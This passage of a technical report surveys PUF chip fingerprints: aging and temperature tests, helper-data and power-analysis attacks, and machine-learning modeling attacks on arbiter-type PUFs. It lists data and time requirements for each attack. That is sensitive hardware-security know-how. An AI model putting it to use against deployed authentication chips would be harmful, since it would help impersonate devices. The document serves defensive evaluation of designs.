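The plain code-offset design is harder to attack this way, but not immune. If an attacker XORs the helper data with another valid codeword, the chip recovers a secret that differs from the original in a known way. Hashing the secret hides that relationship from anything that uses the key. Flipping single helper bits can still reveal which cells are noisy.

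A stronger defense, which Delvaux credits to Boyen and colleagues, hashes the recovered secret together with the helper data to produce the key, so any change to the helper data changes the key. The chip also stores a separate check value and does not correct more than a set number of errors. Storing only a hash of the correct key is weaker because, in many of these attacks, the attacker only needs to learn whether recovery succeeded.

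Power analysis targets the running decoder. A circuit's power consumption depends slightly on the bits it processes, and the decoder processes the new response XORed with the helper data. An attacker who supplies many versions of the helper data changes the decoder's input in known ways while the response stays nearly constant. The attacker can then recover the response by comparing the power measurements with predictions for each possible response value. Delvaux cites two research groups that recovered secret responses from code-offset designs this way.

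One countermeasure is to XOR the decoder's input with a fresh random codeword at every startup. The BCH and repetition codes here are linear, so XORing two codewords gives another codeword. The decoder therefore works on a different codeword each time, but the errors stay in the same positions. The chip removes the random codeword after decoding. The countermeasure requires a random number generator that the attacker cannot observe or control.

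The maker can also sign the helper data, and the chip can check the signature before decoding. An attacker then can't feed the decoder chosen values, but can still take ordinary power measurements. The hash-based checks come too late to block chosen values, because the chip has to run the decoder before it can do those checks. A signature check needs the maker's public key in memory that the attacker can't rewrite, which Delvaux regards as the weak point of the approach.

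### Who to trust at enrollment

During enrollment in the sensor design, the device sends its raw startup readings to a server, which picks the stable cells. Anyone who keeps a copy of those readings can rebuild the key later, so the server's operator has to be trustworthy for the life of the device. If the chip handles enrollment itself, only the helper data and the public key need to leave it. Where an external tester needs access to the response, Delvaux's designs permanently disable the connection after enrollment.

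Lebedev and colleagues designed Sanctum on the assumption that the manufacturer is "honest but curious", meaning that it builds the chip as specified, without backdoors, but might try to learn the keys, for instance by running enrollment many times. Because each key comes from the chip itself, such a manufacturer cannot give several chips the same key or keep copies to leak later. But buyers still have to trust it to sign only keys that come from real chips. If a signing station accepts any public key it receives, someone can generate a key pair on a laptop and get a valid certificate for a chip that doesn't exist.

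In OpenTitan, an open-source security chip project, the factory's provisioning equipment can generate the secret and load it into the device, or the device can generate its own. Generating the secret on the device keeps it from the factory, but the provisioning equipment signs the device's certificate in either case, so whoever holds the signing key still controls certification.

That control could help with overproduction. Surplus chips can still generate working keys, but if the designer holds the signing key and certifies only as many chips as it ordered, a surplus chip will get its own certificate only if the factory submits its key in place of an official chip's.

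## Testing whether the fingerprint survives heat and age

Designers have to choose the error-correcting code before the first chip ships, so they need tests to predict how many response bits will be wrong when a chip is old and hot. Temperature and supply voltage disturb the response only while they differ from their values at enrollment. But aging alters the transistors, and the errors it causes build up over months and years.

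### Setting up the test

The tester enrolls each chip, usually at room temperature and normal voltage, and then measures its error rate under other conditions. Zeinzinger and colleagues averaged 50 readings to get each board's reference. Tests for consumer products customarily go to −40 and +85 °C, and to supply voltages 10% above and below normal. In *PUFs: Myth, Fact or Busted?* (2012), Katzenbeisser, Kocabaş and colleagues used these limits to compare five kinds of PUF, with 20 to 60 readings per condition.

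The number of chips a test needs depends on what it measures. Reading a few chips thousands of times can show how noisy their cells are, but not whether a particular cell starts as 1 on most chips, because each chip provides only one example of that cell. In *PUF for the Commons*, Kietzmann, Schmidt and Wählisch put the error in an estimate of min-entropy across devices at about 10% with 100 devices. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of devices, so halving it takes 400.

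To measure aging, the tester can either wait for years or speed it up with heat and extra voltage. Masoumian, Maes and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling and Analysis of Aging Impact on SRAM PUFs*, calculate the acceleration as

AF = (V_stress / V_normal)^(α/n) × exp[(E/k) × (1/T_stress − 1/T_normal) / n]

V is the supply voltage, T is the temperature in kelvins and k is Boltzmann's constant. The values α = 3.5, n = 0.25 and E = −0.02 electronvolts come from experiments on transistors. With these numbers, a chip at 75 °C ages only 1.56 times as fast as one at 25 °C, so 18 weeks in the oven are equivalent to about 28 weeks of use at 25 °C.

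Voltage has a much stronger effect, because the formula raises it to the 14th power. A test at 125 °C with 20% extra voltage would speed up aging about 28 times and fit ten years into just over four months. But the result depends heavily on the exponent. If the true exponent were 10, the extra voltage would speed up aging by a factor of 6 instead of 13, and the same test would represent only about five years.

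### Heat, cold and supply voltage

Katzenbeisser and colleagues tested 96 custom chips made with a 65-nanometer process. (Newer generations of manufacturing technology have smaller numbers.) Each chip held several copies of SRAM, ring-oscillator and arbiter PUFs. It also held two other designs, one using the startup values of latches and the other using those of flip-flops, another kind of one-bit storage circuit.

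The researchers counted errors and also compressed each PUF's responses. Random data doesn't compress, so if a file shrinks to 77% of its original size, its entropy is at most about 77% of its original length.

| PUF type | Error rate | Compressed size at −40 °C | At 25 °C | At 85 °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRAM | Below 10% in every test | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Ring oscillator | Below 10% in every test | 77% | 77% | 77% |
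| Arbiter | Below 10% in every test | No data | 51% | No data |
| Flip-flop | Varied widely, much higher at both extremes | 77% | 87% | 98% |
| Latch | Varied widely, much higher at both extremes | 84% | 70% | 53% |

SRAM did best overall. But the 77% for ring oscillators is far too high. The file contained all 32,640 pairwise comparisons of each PUF's 256 rings, and those comparisons hold at most log2(256!), or 1,684, bits of information, about 5% of the file. The compression program missed most of this redundancy. Such a test can give good evidence that a PUF is weak, but it can't prove that one is strong.

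Temperature also changed the balance of ones and zeros in the latch and flip-flop PUFs. By this measure, flip-flops lost entropy in the cold and latches lost it in the heat, so an attacker who controlled the temperature could make the responses easier to guess.

Changing the supply voltage by 10% raised error rates only slightly. When the researchers ran an encryption circuit on the same chip, only the arbiter PUFs made significantly more errors, mainly those closest to the circuit. The ring oscillators did better in this test than in the FPGA test by Wild and colleagues, where a much more extreme block of switching logic strongly biased some comparisons.

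Katzenbeisser and most of the other authors worked at universities, but the raw data for −40 and +85 °C came from Intrinsic ID, a Dutch company (now part of Synopsys) that sold SRAM PUFs and helped develop the test chip.

Error rates can differ considerably between chips from the same product line. Zeinzinger and colleagues tested two related microcontrollers made with a 90-nanometer process, using 14 boards of each. The table gives their average error rates, measured against a reference taken at 25 °C.

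| Microcontroller | 10 °C | 25 °C | 50 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| STM32F401RE | 5.29% | 3.87% | 5.35% |
| STM32F446RE | 6.79% | 4.24% | 7.72% |

The highest error rate on any F446RE board was 11.4%, at 50 °C, while the F401RE boards rarely exceeded 6.5%. The paper, which went online in 2026 but has a 2023 copyright date, doesn't explain the difference. Testing only at room temperature would have made the two chips look almost equally good and led to an error-correcting code that was too weak. A fuzzy extractor set to tolerate five wrong bits out of 128 recovered the fingerprint at 25 °C but failed at 10 and 50 °C.

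The errors increased in both directions because they depend on the difference from the enrollment temperature, so it is sensible to enroll near the middle of the expected range. For SRAM, the relevant range is the temperature at startup. A server restarting after a night switched off may be at room temperature, but one restarting after a crash is still hot. Unlike these errors, noise between readings at the same temperature was lowest at 10 °C and highest at 50 °C.

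### How far ring oscillators drift with temperature

The largest set of ring-oscillator measurements here comes from *Large Scale RO PUF Analysis over Slice Type, Evaluation Time and Temperature*, by Hesselbarth, Wilde and colleagues. They measured 6,592 rings on each of 217 FPGAs from a 28-nanometer process, repeated each measurement 100 times at room temperature, and made the data public. Rings of the same type on one chip differed in speed by about 1%, while repeated readings of one ring differed by only about 0.013%, so most comparisons between rings should be very stable at a constant temperature.

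The team then put 50 of the boards in a temperature chamber and measured them from 5 to 55 °C. On these chips the rings sped up as they warmed, leveled off at around 45 °C and began to slow at 55 °C. Some rings responded more strongly than others, which can change the fingerprint. If one ring is 500 kHz faster than its partner at 25 °C, but the partner gains 10 kHz more per degree, the partner is faster above 75 °C and the bit is wrong.

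Hesselbarth and colleagues estimated how many pairs would change places in this way. If frequencies and temperature responses both follow bell curves, the share is

P = (1/π) × arctan(ΔT × σθ / σf)

where ΔT is the change in temperature, σf is the spread of the rings' frequencies and σθ is the spread of their temperature responses. For the worst of the six ring types, σf was 4,882 kHz and σθ was about 9 kHz per degree. That gives an error rate of 3.5% for a rise of 60 °C and 5.8% for a rise of 100 °C.

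Both figures are extrapolated to 85 and 125 °C from measurements that went no higher than 55 °C. The extrapolation is linear, although the measured speeds follow a curve. The figures also leave out ordinary noise, voltage changes and aging. A designer can use them to compare layouts, but would need measurements at the real upper temperature limit before choosing a code.

### How a memory cell wears out

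SRAM fingerprints age mainly through bias temperature instability. While a transistor is switched on, its threshold voltage slowly rises, and heat speeds up the rise. The effect is usually strongest in the upper transistors of the cell, which largely decide its startup value.

In the earlier example, a cell's upper transistors begin to conduct at 400 and 420 millivolts. The 400-millivolt transistor switches on first at power-up and stays on for as long as the cell holds its startup value. After some months, this might raise its threshold to 410 millivolts, while the other's is still about 420. The gap between them would then be half as large, so noise would determine the startup value more often, making the cell less reliable.

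Frequent restarts slow this process. Once the thresholds are nearly equal, the cell sometimes starts with the opposite value, which ages the other transistor and widens the gap again. If the chip stays on for months, a cell that software never overwrites holds the same value throughout, so the same transistor keeps aging.

The remedy is to store the opposite of the startup pattern once the chip has derived its key. This ages the weaker of the two transistors that determine each cell's startup value, which widens the difference between them. Masoumian and colleagues simulated 400 cells with and without these writes. After about three simulated years, a code would have to correct 17.5% of the cells if they kept their startup values, but only 4.5% if they stored the opposite values. At 17.5%, the example code from the discussion of key recovery would fail about once in 120 startups.

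Anti-aging writes create security risks. Anyone who can read the opposite pattern can flip every bit and obtain the fingerprint, so the chip must keep other software out of that memory. An attacker who controls what the memory holds can also use the method in reverse to degrade the fingerprint.

Another aging mechanism, hot carrier injection, can be useful before enrollment. It occurs when fast-moving charges damage a transistor and raise its threshold voltage. Some designers briefly apply a high voltage to the weaker side of each cell to permanently increase the mismatch. This requires specially designed cells, so it doesn't suit a chip's ordinary SRAM.

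### Two years of measurements and ten-year-old boards

Wang and colleagues, in *Long-term Continuous Assessment of SRAM PUF and Source of Random Numbers* (2020), measured aging without speeding it up. From February 2017 to February 2019, they switched 16 Arduino boards on and off every 5.4 seconds and read one kilobyte of SRAM each time, collecting about 175 million readings. They compared 1,000 readings per board each month with that board's first reading.

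| Average over 16 boards | At the start | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| Bits that differ from the first reading | 2.49% | 2.97% |
| Cells that gave the same value 1,000 times | 85.9% | 83.7% |
| Cells that started as 1 | 62.70% | 62.70% |
| Bits that differ between two boards | 46.79% | 46.80% |

The number of wrong bits rose by 19.3%, which is only about 39 more bits out of 8,192. Uniqueness did not change. Reliability worsened faster in the first year than in the second, as expected from the self-limiting process.

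Wang and colleagues concluded that an earlier accelerated test had overestimated aging. In that test, the error rate rose from 5.3% to 7.2% over the equivalent of two years, a relative increase of about 1.28% a month, compared with 0.74% on the Arduino boards. The two tests used different chips, so the comparison is imperfect. The Arduinos also stayed at room temperature and restarted about 11 million times each, so their results are a poor guide to how a hot chip that seldom restarts would age. Rui Wang, the first author, was working at Intrinsic ID by 2022.

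Kietzmann and colleagues studied 708 small sensor boards, which outside users can program remotely through a French research network. The chips dated from about 2012 and had sat in ordinary offices for most of a decade. Average uniqueness was about 48%, and min-entropy about 0.75 bits per cell. With so many boards, they could also see that cells in certain positions tended to start with the same value on different boards, in a pattern that repeated every 32 bits.

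Kietzmann and colleagues found signs of wear in the memory that software had used most. The first 26.5 kilobytes or so had a slightly higher share of ones than the rest, and typical programs on these boards needed 22 to 28 kilobytes. The share of ones was also about a quarter of a percentage point higher on the more heavily used half of the boards. They therefore placed their fingerprint in a less used part of the memory. Any designer who adds an SRAM PUF by firmware could do the same.

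The study examined boards in real use, but nobody had recorded their fingerprints in 2012. It can therefore show that heavily used memory differs from lightly used memory, but not how many bits changed over the years. The paper's error rate, about 6% on average and 8.6% at worst, comes from roughly 700 restarts of a single board and measures present-day noise. Most of the boards had run experiments for only 2,500 to 8,000 hours in total, and a server that never switches off reaches 8,000 hours in 11 months.

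### Newer transistors

Most of the chips in these tests have flat, or planar, transistors. Since about the 16-nanometer generation, leading manufacturers have built transistors with raised fins, a design called FinFET. *SRAM PUF Quality and Reliability Comparison* (2017), by Narasimham and colleagues, compared 28-nanometer planar memory with 16-nanometer FinFET memory. Masoumian and colleagues cite it as showing that aging had a larger effect on the FinFET memory. But the paper also found better PUF quality at 16 nanometers and described the bits that aging made unstable as a reasonably small percentage of the total.

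Masoumian and colleagues' own measurements are less reassuring. They tested two memories on each of two commercial boards with 14-nanometer chips. The memories stored their startup values at 75 °C for up to 18 weeks, with periodic readings at 25 °C. The error rate began at 4% to 6% and rose steadily but stayed below 13%. Anti-aging writes lowered the error rate in the same memories. Four of the seven authors worked for the vendor Synopsys, but the result does not make a strong case for an unprotected SRAM PUF.

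The paper compares its increase of 1 to 1.2 percentage points a month with the 0.74% that Wang and colleagues reported, but the 0.74% is relative growth. In percentage points, the Arduino boards gained only about 0.02 a month, so the 14-nanometer memories worsened roughly 50 times as fast. Some of that difference probably comes from the heat and from holding one pattern continuously, and the tests can't separate these causes from the change in transistors.

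The paper also extends its trend in a straight line, which gives an increase of at least 36 percentage points in three years. A chip would then match its own record little better than a different chip would. This projection is almost certainly too pessimistic, because the paper's simulation gives 17.5% for about the same period. However, the measurements stop after the equivalent of half a year, so they can't show when the rise levels off.

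Heat can also make newer memories more predictable. *Modeling and Analysis of SRAM PUF Bias Patterns* (Masoumian, Maes and colleagues, 2023), a study mostly by Intrinsic ID staff, reports stripes in the startup patterns of 7- and 14-nanometer chips, with groups of columns leaning alternately toward 1 and 0. On the 7-nanometer chip, the stripes became stronger as the temperature rose from 0 to 45 °C, the highest temperature tested. The proposed cause is uneven wiring between the power supply and the two halves of each cell, with neighboring groups laid out as mirror images.

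The usual check for bias, which measures the share of ones across the whole memory, would miss a bias that varies by column. If 56% of cells start as 1 in half the columns and 44% do in the other half, the memory has exactly 50% ones overall. An attacker who knows the layout can still guess each bit correctly 56% of the time, which leaves about 0.84 bits of min-entropy per cell. A tester therefore has to check for bias by position, at both room and high temperature.

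### What is missing for chips that run hot for years

*Extending Silicon Lifetime* (Babu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of chip aging, reports that aging gets worse with smaller transistors, higher temperatures and higher voltages. It describes AI training as particularly demanding, since training a large model can take hundreds of GPU-years. A processor that runs continuously for five years accumulates about 43,800 hours, while the 14-nanometer test lasted about 3,000 hours and covered two boards. The 7-nanometer measurements did not include aging, and neither study covered a process newer than 7 nanometers.

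The aging tests also took their readings at or near room temperature, and the temperature tests did not track how the same chips aged. The worst case for an error-correcting code is a chip that is both old and far from its enrollment temperature. The error rate in that case can't safely be estimated by adding the rates from the two kinds of test, because aging leaves more cells nearly balanced, and a change in temperature is most likely to flip those cells.

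Evidence on how ring oscillators age is even thinner. Bias temperature instability slows them too, and comparing two rings cancels only the slowdown they share. Hesselbarth and colleagues did not test aging, and they note that an earlier public dataset came from 193 FPGAs borrowed from students, so nobody knows how much those chips had already been used.

Enrolling an old chip again would reset its error count, but each new set of helper data gives an attacker more information. Someone who wants an SRAM fingerprint to last should therefore ask the supplier for an aging test on the same process and memory design as the product. The test should use dozens of chips, with the same data left in memory as the finished firmware will leave, including any anti-aging writes the product uses. At each stage, the tester should read the chips at both ends of the startup temperature range and report the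 worst chip as well as the average. The supplier will often have to run the test because it controls the memory design, but an outside laboratory can repeat the analysis if the supplier releases the raw readings.

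## Testing whether responses can be predicted

Even a PUF that stays stable for years can't reliably prove a component's identity if an attacker can predict its responses. A weak PUF largely avoids this problem by keeping its response inside the chip. A strong PUF responds to challenges from outside, so anyone who can send it challenges or intercept its exchanges can collect challenge-response pairs. For most of the well-known electronic designs, researchers have shown that a modest number of these pairs is enough to predict the other responses.

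### What a strong PUF was meant to save

The server checks a strong PUF only by comparing its responses with unused challenge-response pairs from enrollment, and it can tolerate a few wrong bits, so the chip needs no stored key, error correction or cryptography. This matters most in very cheap products. *The Gap Between Promise and Reality* (Becker, 2015) examined commercial radio tags that cost only a few cents and authenticate themselves with a strong PUF.

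A PUF with 64-bit challenges has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible challenge-response pairs, and reading them all at a million per second would take more than 580,000 years. An attacker therefore can't record every pair, but the responses may still be easy to predict. *Modeling Attacks on Physical Unclonable Functions* (Rührmair, Sehnke and colleagues, 2010) treats unpredictability as a separate requirement, meaning that even someone who knows many pairs should find it difficult to predict the response to a random new challenge.

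### The race inside an arbiter PUF

Most strong PUFs build on the arbiter PUF, which sends a pulse down two parallel paths at once. The paths run through a row of stages, and each bit of the challenge controls one stage. The two signals go straight through a stage if its bit is 0 and swap paths if it is 1. At the end, a latch called the arbiter outputs 1 if the signal on the top path arrives first and 0 otherwise.

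Let Dᵢ be the top signal's lead after stage i. A straight stage keeps the existing lead and adds a small amount of its own, aᵢ. A crossed stage turns a lead into an equal deficit and adds a different amount, bᵢ:

Dᵢ = Dᵢ₋₁ + aᵢ if cᵢ = 0

Dᵢ = −Dᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ if cᵢ = 1

The factor (1 − 2cᵢ) is +1 for a straight stage and −1 for a crossed one, so it can replace the two cases. The stage's own contribution becomes (aᵢ + bᵢ)/2 + (1 − 2cᵢ)(aᵢ − bᵢ)/2. Every later crossed stage reverses the sign of that contribution, so its effect at the finish depends on a product of these factors. For a PUF with k stages, define

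Φᵢ(c) = (1 − 2cᵢ)(1 − 2cᵢ₊₁) … (1 − 2cₖ), with Φₖ₊₁ = 1

Stage i then contributes Φᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ)/2 + Φᵢ₊₁(aᵢ + bᵢ)/2 to the final lead. Collecting the terms that share a Φ gives

D = w₁Φ₁ + w₂Φ₂ + … + wₖ₊₁Φₖ₊₁ = w·Φ(c)

The first weight is (a₁ − b₁)/2, the last is (aₖ + bₖ)/2, and each one in between is (aᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ₋₁ + aᵢ − bᵢ)/2. The response is the sign of D. Manufacturing fixes the weights, and anyone who sees the challenge can calculate the Φ values, or features. A 64-stage PUF has 2⁶⁴ challenges, but only 65 unknown weights determine all the responses.

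For example, a PUF might have four stages that add +1, −1, −2 and +3 picoseconds to the top signal's lead when the signals go straight, and −3, +3, +4 and +1 picoseconds when they cross. The five weights are then 2, −3, −2, 2 and 2.

| Challenge | Features | Final lead | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0101 | +1, +1, −1, −1, +1 | +1 | 1 |
| 1111 | +1, −1, +1, −1, +1 | +3 | 1 |
| 0011 | +1, +1, +1, −1, +1 | −3 | 0 |
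| 1001 | +1, −1, −1, −1, +1 | +7 | 1 |

Suppose an attacker has seen the first three responses but knows none of the delays. Adding the features in the first two rows and subtracting those in the third gives the features of 1001, so the leads must combine in the same way. The first two leads are positive and the third is negative, so the lead for 1001 must be positive and the response must be 1.

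A linear classifier makes this kind of inference from thousands of responses at once. It searches for weights that make w·Φ positive for every challenge answered with 1 and negative for every challenge answered with 0. It needs the features because a weighted sum of the raw bits generally can't separate the two groups. For example, changing only the last bit of a challenge reverses the sign of every feature except the constant.

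The maker can legitimately use the same model, storing a chip's weights instead of a long list of challenge-response pairs. Becker's tags have an offline mode in which each tag stores its own delay values, encrypted. The reader decrypts them and calculates the tag's expected response.

### Adding more arbiters

Rührmair and colleagues used logistic regression, a standard method for fitting such weights, on a computer worth less than €1,000. They needed 640 pairs and a hundredth of a second to train a model that predicts a 64-stage arbiter PUF's responses with 95% accuracy. They chose 95% because about 5% of a real arbiter PUF's responses change when the temperature varies by 45 °C, so a verifier that accepts the genuine chip under those conditions would also accept the model. If each check uses 128 one-bit responses, an eavesdropper has enough data after five checks.

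Longer chains hardly help. The number of pairs needed is roughly

N ≈ 0.5 × (k + 1)/ε

where ε is the share of wrong predictions. To force an attacker to collect a million pairs for 95% accuracy, the designer would need about 100,000 stages.

Researchers published the first attacks on arbiter PUFs in 2004. According to *Efficient Power and Timing Side Channels*, simple nonlinear elements were then expected to stop these attacks. One such element is the feed-forward loop, in which the result of a race partway along the chain sets a later stage. Another is the XOR arbiter PUF, which gives one challenge to several arbiter PUFs and outputs the XOR of their responses, so an observer learns only whether an odd number of the responses were 1.

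Rührmair and colleagues defeated moderate versions of both designs. For the XOR design, they fitted the weights of all the arbiters together, using the sign of the product of their leads. This training can get stuck and need many restarts, and each added arbiter greatly increases the data and time required. With 64 stages, training took 12,000 pairs and under four minutes for four arbiters, but 200,000 pairs and 31 hours for six. A 64-stage design with eight feed-forward loops required 50,000 pairs, and the best of 40 training runs reached 99.5% accuracy.

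They generated all these pairs in simulation, which leaves out the noise of real circuits. To account for that noise, they randomly flipped some of the training responses and found that the attack on XOR designs still worked when given three to four times as many pairs.

Their results also show that entropy is a poor guide to how hard responses are to predict. Eight XORed arbiters with 256 stages each contain about as much randomness as a single arbiter with 2,048 stages. But by their formula, a model would need only about 20,000 challenge-response pairs to predict the single arbiter with 95% accuracy, far fewer than it would need for the much smaller XOR of six arbiters.

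By 2015, the best attacks of this type needed 50 million pairs for eight arbiters of 64 stages and 400 million for seven of 128 stages. Designers seemed able to stay ahead by adding arbiters, but this made the output less stable, since one wrong arbiter flips it. In Becker's simulations, a single arbiter repeated its response 98% of the time, compared with 86.2% for eight XORed together and 63.7% for 32.

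### Learning from unstable responses

Becker used that instability as information. If the same challenge gives different responses on repeated readings, at least one arbiter must have had a close race. The pattern of unstable challenges is therefore statistically related to the close races in each individual arbiter, even though the output combines the arbiters' results.

The attack starts with a guess at one arbiter's weights, predicts which challenges would produce a close race in that arbiter, and compares them with the challenges whose responses were unstable in practice. It then changes the weights at random, keeps the versions that match best, and repeats. Once it has modeled one arbiter, it searches for another. Each additional arbiter adds noise to the search instead of multiplying its difficulty, and the number of challenge-response pairs needed grows far more slowly than before.

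Ordinary logistic regression was enough to model Becker's commercial tags, which combined four arbiters. It modeled a tag in a few seconds from 1,024 responses, which an attacker could collect in 172 milliseconds by running the tag's protocol four times. The model was 85.8% accurate, close to the tag's own reliability of 87.5%, and the test software accepted as genuine a programmable card running the model. To try the new attack on real hardware, Becker XORed the outputs of eight tags, making 32 arbiters. The resulting model predicted 55.6% of the responses, almost as many as the 56.3% that the combined tags reproduced when queried again.

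The interpose PUF, proposed in 2018, was designed to resist this attack. It has two XOR arbiter PUFs, and the response of the upper one becomes an extra challenge bit for the lower one. Its designers argued that attacks based on stability could not model the upper arbiters accurately. According to *Unified Framework for Qualifying Security Boundary of PUFs Against Machine Learning Attacks* (Fei, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a group that included three of those designers broke it in 2020 by splitting it into its parts and modeling them in turn.

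Neural networks made unfamiliar designs easier to attack because they can fit a nonlinear circuit without a method built for it, but they usually need more data. According to Fei and colleagues, a 2022 neural-network attack on 64-stage designs needed 2,000 challenge-response pairs to exceed 90% accuracy with one arbiter, 30,000 with four, 2 million with six and 20 million with seven. Logistic regression had needed fewer pairs for four and six arbiters in 2010.

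Attacks are more powerful when they combine a neural network with stability measurements. *A Low-Dimension High-Fidelity Reliability Representation for Reliability-based Machine Learning Modeling* (Li and Zhuang, 2024) compares several such attacks in simulation. The best attack trained a network to predict both the response and how often it would change. The table includes two of the paper's results.

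| Year | Target | Information used | Pairs | Training time | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | One arbiter, 64 stages | Responses | 640 | 0.01 seconds | 95% |
| 2010 | XOR of four, 64 stages | Responses | 12,000 | 3.7 minutes | 99% |
| 2010 | XOR of six, 64 stages | Responses | 200,000 | 31 hours | 99% |
| 2015 | Commercial tag, four arbiters | Responses | 1,024 | A few seconds | 85.8% |
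| 2015 | XOR of eight, 128 stages | Stability | 300,000 | 3.3 hours | 95.3% |
| 2015 | XOR of 32, 128 stages | Stability | 2 million | 60 hours | 83.6% |
| 2024 | XOR of 16, 64 stages | Both | 1.5 million | 50 minutes | 95% |
| 2024 | Interpose, eight and eight arbiters, 64 stages | Both | 3 million | 6 hours | 95% |

The computers ranged from a cheap desktop to a large cluster, so small differences in training time mean little. In the attacks that use stability, each challenge-response pair also represents several readings of the same challenge. An attacker can get these readings by querying the chip directly, but not by eavesdropping on a server that uses each challenge only once.

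Designers can try to remove the instability. Li and Zhuang built XOR and interpose PUFs on FPGAs that measured every response several times internally and output the majority value. With five votes, the best attack still succeeded on 90% of the XOR PUFs. With 50 votes, no existing attack succeeded using a million pairs. The researchers then found that the network had performed poorly partly because it had a separate output for every possible count of ones, more than 1,000 in some runs. A more compact encoding let them break PUFs with many votes too.

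XOR arbiter PUFs may be predictable even if their responses are perfectly stable. *Breaking XOR Arbiter PUFs without Reliability Information* (2023), which also appeared as *Breaking XOR Arbiter PUFs with Chosen Challenge Attack* (2023), describes a way to model them when the attacker can't repeat any measurement. The main condition is that the attacker must choose the challenges, so eavesdropping is not enough.

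### Many unbroken designs, little proof

Ferens and colleagues reviewed 222 papers, most of them published from 2013 to 2024, and found 281 PUF implementations and 275 attempts at modeling. They found no known attack on many designs, but called the apparent abundance of secure PUFs an "illusion". New designs are usually tested against attacks developed for older circuits, and researchers rarely develop new attacks for a design that hardly anyone uses. A design may therefore have no known attack only because few researchers were interested in attacking it.

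Fei and colleagues propose a test that doesn't depend on any particular learning method. They simulate at least a million PUFs of one design and group those that give the same responses to the challenges an attacker has seen. They then measure how consistently the PUFs in each group give the same response to new challenges. If most of them do, an attacker who knows only the earlier responses can make a good guess at the new one. Every design they tested showed some bias after just one known response. This included the configurable tristate PUF, which they conclude is not secure, although they say nobody has yet broken it.

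Bias shows that responses are not independent, which is unavoidable when a limited number of components determines the responses to an enormous number of challenges. It doesn't show how many challenge-response pairs an attacker would need to build a useful model. The test also becomes unreliable as the number of known responses grows. If a million simulated PUFs are grouped by their known responses and spread evenly, each group has only about four members after 18 responses. Even if the next response were random, the majority answer in a group of four would match 69% of the members on average, which would look like 69% accuracy. Designers can use the test to spot a leak early, but real attacks use thousands or millions of pairs.

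### What an accuracy figure leaves out

Karimian recommends reporting the smallest number of pairs at which an attack reaches a chosen accuracy, because an attacker may need very different amounts of data to model two PUFs equally well. Evaluators then have to compare that number with how many pairs an attacker could collect. Suppose a PUF withstands modeling until an attacker knows 50 million pairs. If each check reveals 256 pairs, an eavesdropper would have to record about 195,000 checks. Someone holding the chip could read all 50 million pairs in 2.3 hours at the speed of Becker's tags.

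The prediction accuracy needed to break a PUF also depends on the chip. An accuracy of 85.8% was enough to impersonate one tag, because the tag itself produced the correct response only 87.5% of the time.

Acharya, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Design and Development of an ML/DL Attack Resistance of RC-Based PUF*, report a test that makes their design look safer than the evidence warrants. Their PUF uses resistors and capacitors and takes 32-bit challenges. They collected 80,000 challenge-response pairs for each configuration and trained five common types of model on 70% of them. The models predicted between 50% and 53% of the response bits correctly on unseen challenges. They took this as strong evidence that nobody can learn the responses.

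But about 55% of the response bits were ones, so always guessing 1 would have beaten all five models. The researchers had trained each model until it reproduced its training data perfectly, which encourages memorization, and had given it only the raw challenge bits, with no features based on the circuit. They also used 56,000 training pairs, fewer than the 80,000 that Rührmair and colleagues used in 2010 to break five XORed arbiters. An attacker might not need a model anyway, because there are only about 4.3 billion 32-bit challenges and a table of every response would fit in 17 gigabytes. Reading every response could take as little as 38 hours with the longer of the team's two pulses, 32 microseconds.

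A convincing test would give attackers the full circuit design, let them choose and repeat challenges, and pay them to develop an attack for that circuit. It would report how accuracy changes with the number of challenge-response pairs, so that buyers can tell whether the attack failed or just needed more data. Even then, the result would apply only to known attacks, because no strong PUF in Ferens and colleagues' review combines a practical circuit with a formal proof that it resists modeling.

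### Limiting or disguising the responses

To reduce what an attacker can learn, a chip can be designed to answer only a server that has proved its identity, and the chip and server can limit how many challenge-response pairs they ever reveal. However, the chip must then verify the server and enforce the limit even when an attacker switches it off and on, which probably requires the kind of permanent memory that a strong PUF was supposed to avoid. The limit also means that the chip can be checked only a fixed number of times before its maker must retire it or accept more risk.

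Choosing the limit is difficult because attacks improve. For eight XORed arbiters of 64 stages, the number of challenge-response pairs needed for an attack fell from 50 million in 2015 to 100,000 in the 2024 comparison, where the attackers could also measure the stability of responses. Even a hundredfold safety margin would not have covered that change.

In *Designing Short-Stage CDC-XPUFs*, Li and Zhuang (2024) prefer to change the circuit. Their chip runs each race three times: once normally, once with extra delay on the top path, and once with extra delay on the bottom path. It uses the challenge only if all three responses match, which means the race wasn't close. Each arbiter also gets a different challenge. This should remove most of the information that stability-based attacks use, but it doesn't protect against attacks that don't use that information. The system also has to discard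 some challenges and transmit many more bits for the rest. Eight arbiters of 64 stages need 512 challenge bits instead of 64, so Li and Zhuang use shorter chains to reduce the number of bits.

Other designs scramble the challenge, the response or both before anyone outside sees them. Ferens and colleagues found some form of this in 63% of the designs they reviewed. Scrambling often fails when the added logic is simple enough to model. One attack on a scheme that disguised the challenges reached 92% accuracy with 500,000 challenge-response pairs and five hours of training. Ferens and colleagues advise against more work on scrambling and favor selecting challenges that reveal as little as possible to an attacker, an approach they have also developed. A table in their review includes a model that reached about 95% accuracy against this approach with 90,000 pairs.

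### Adding cryptography or keeping the response inside

A cryptographic hash protects responses much better than improvised scrambling. The chip hashes its response and sends only the result, which leaves a learning algorithm no pattern to fit. Rührmair and colleagues consider this a successful defense against attackers who can't probe the signals inside the chip.

But hashing removes the error tolerance that made strong PUFs simple, because one wrong bit changes the whole hash. In *Using Preformed Resistive Random Access Memory*, Garrard, Hardy and colleagues (2025) built a strong PUF that compares the electrical resistances of pairs of memory cells, then hashes the resulting bits with a number used only once. They excluded about a third of the cells and a further 12% of the pairs to get the bit error rate just under 0.03%. At that rate, about 7% of 256-bit responses would still contain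 an error, so the system has to correct them or try again. The server also keeps measurements of every cell, and anyone who stole them could calculate the chip's responses.

A chip with a hash function and error handling has most of what it needs to use a weak PUF. It can then sign the verifier's random numbers with a key from the code-offset method described earlier, and an eavesdropper can record any number of checks without learning to predict the next signature. The extra circuits could be a serious expense on a tag that costs a few cents, but they take up a negligible share of the silicon on a large processor, so there is little reason to accept the risks of a strong PUF there.

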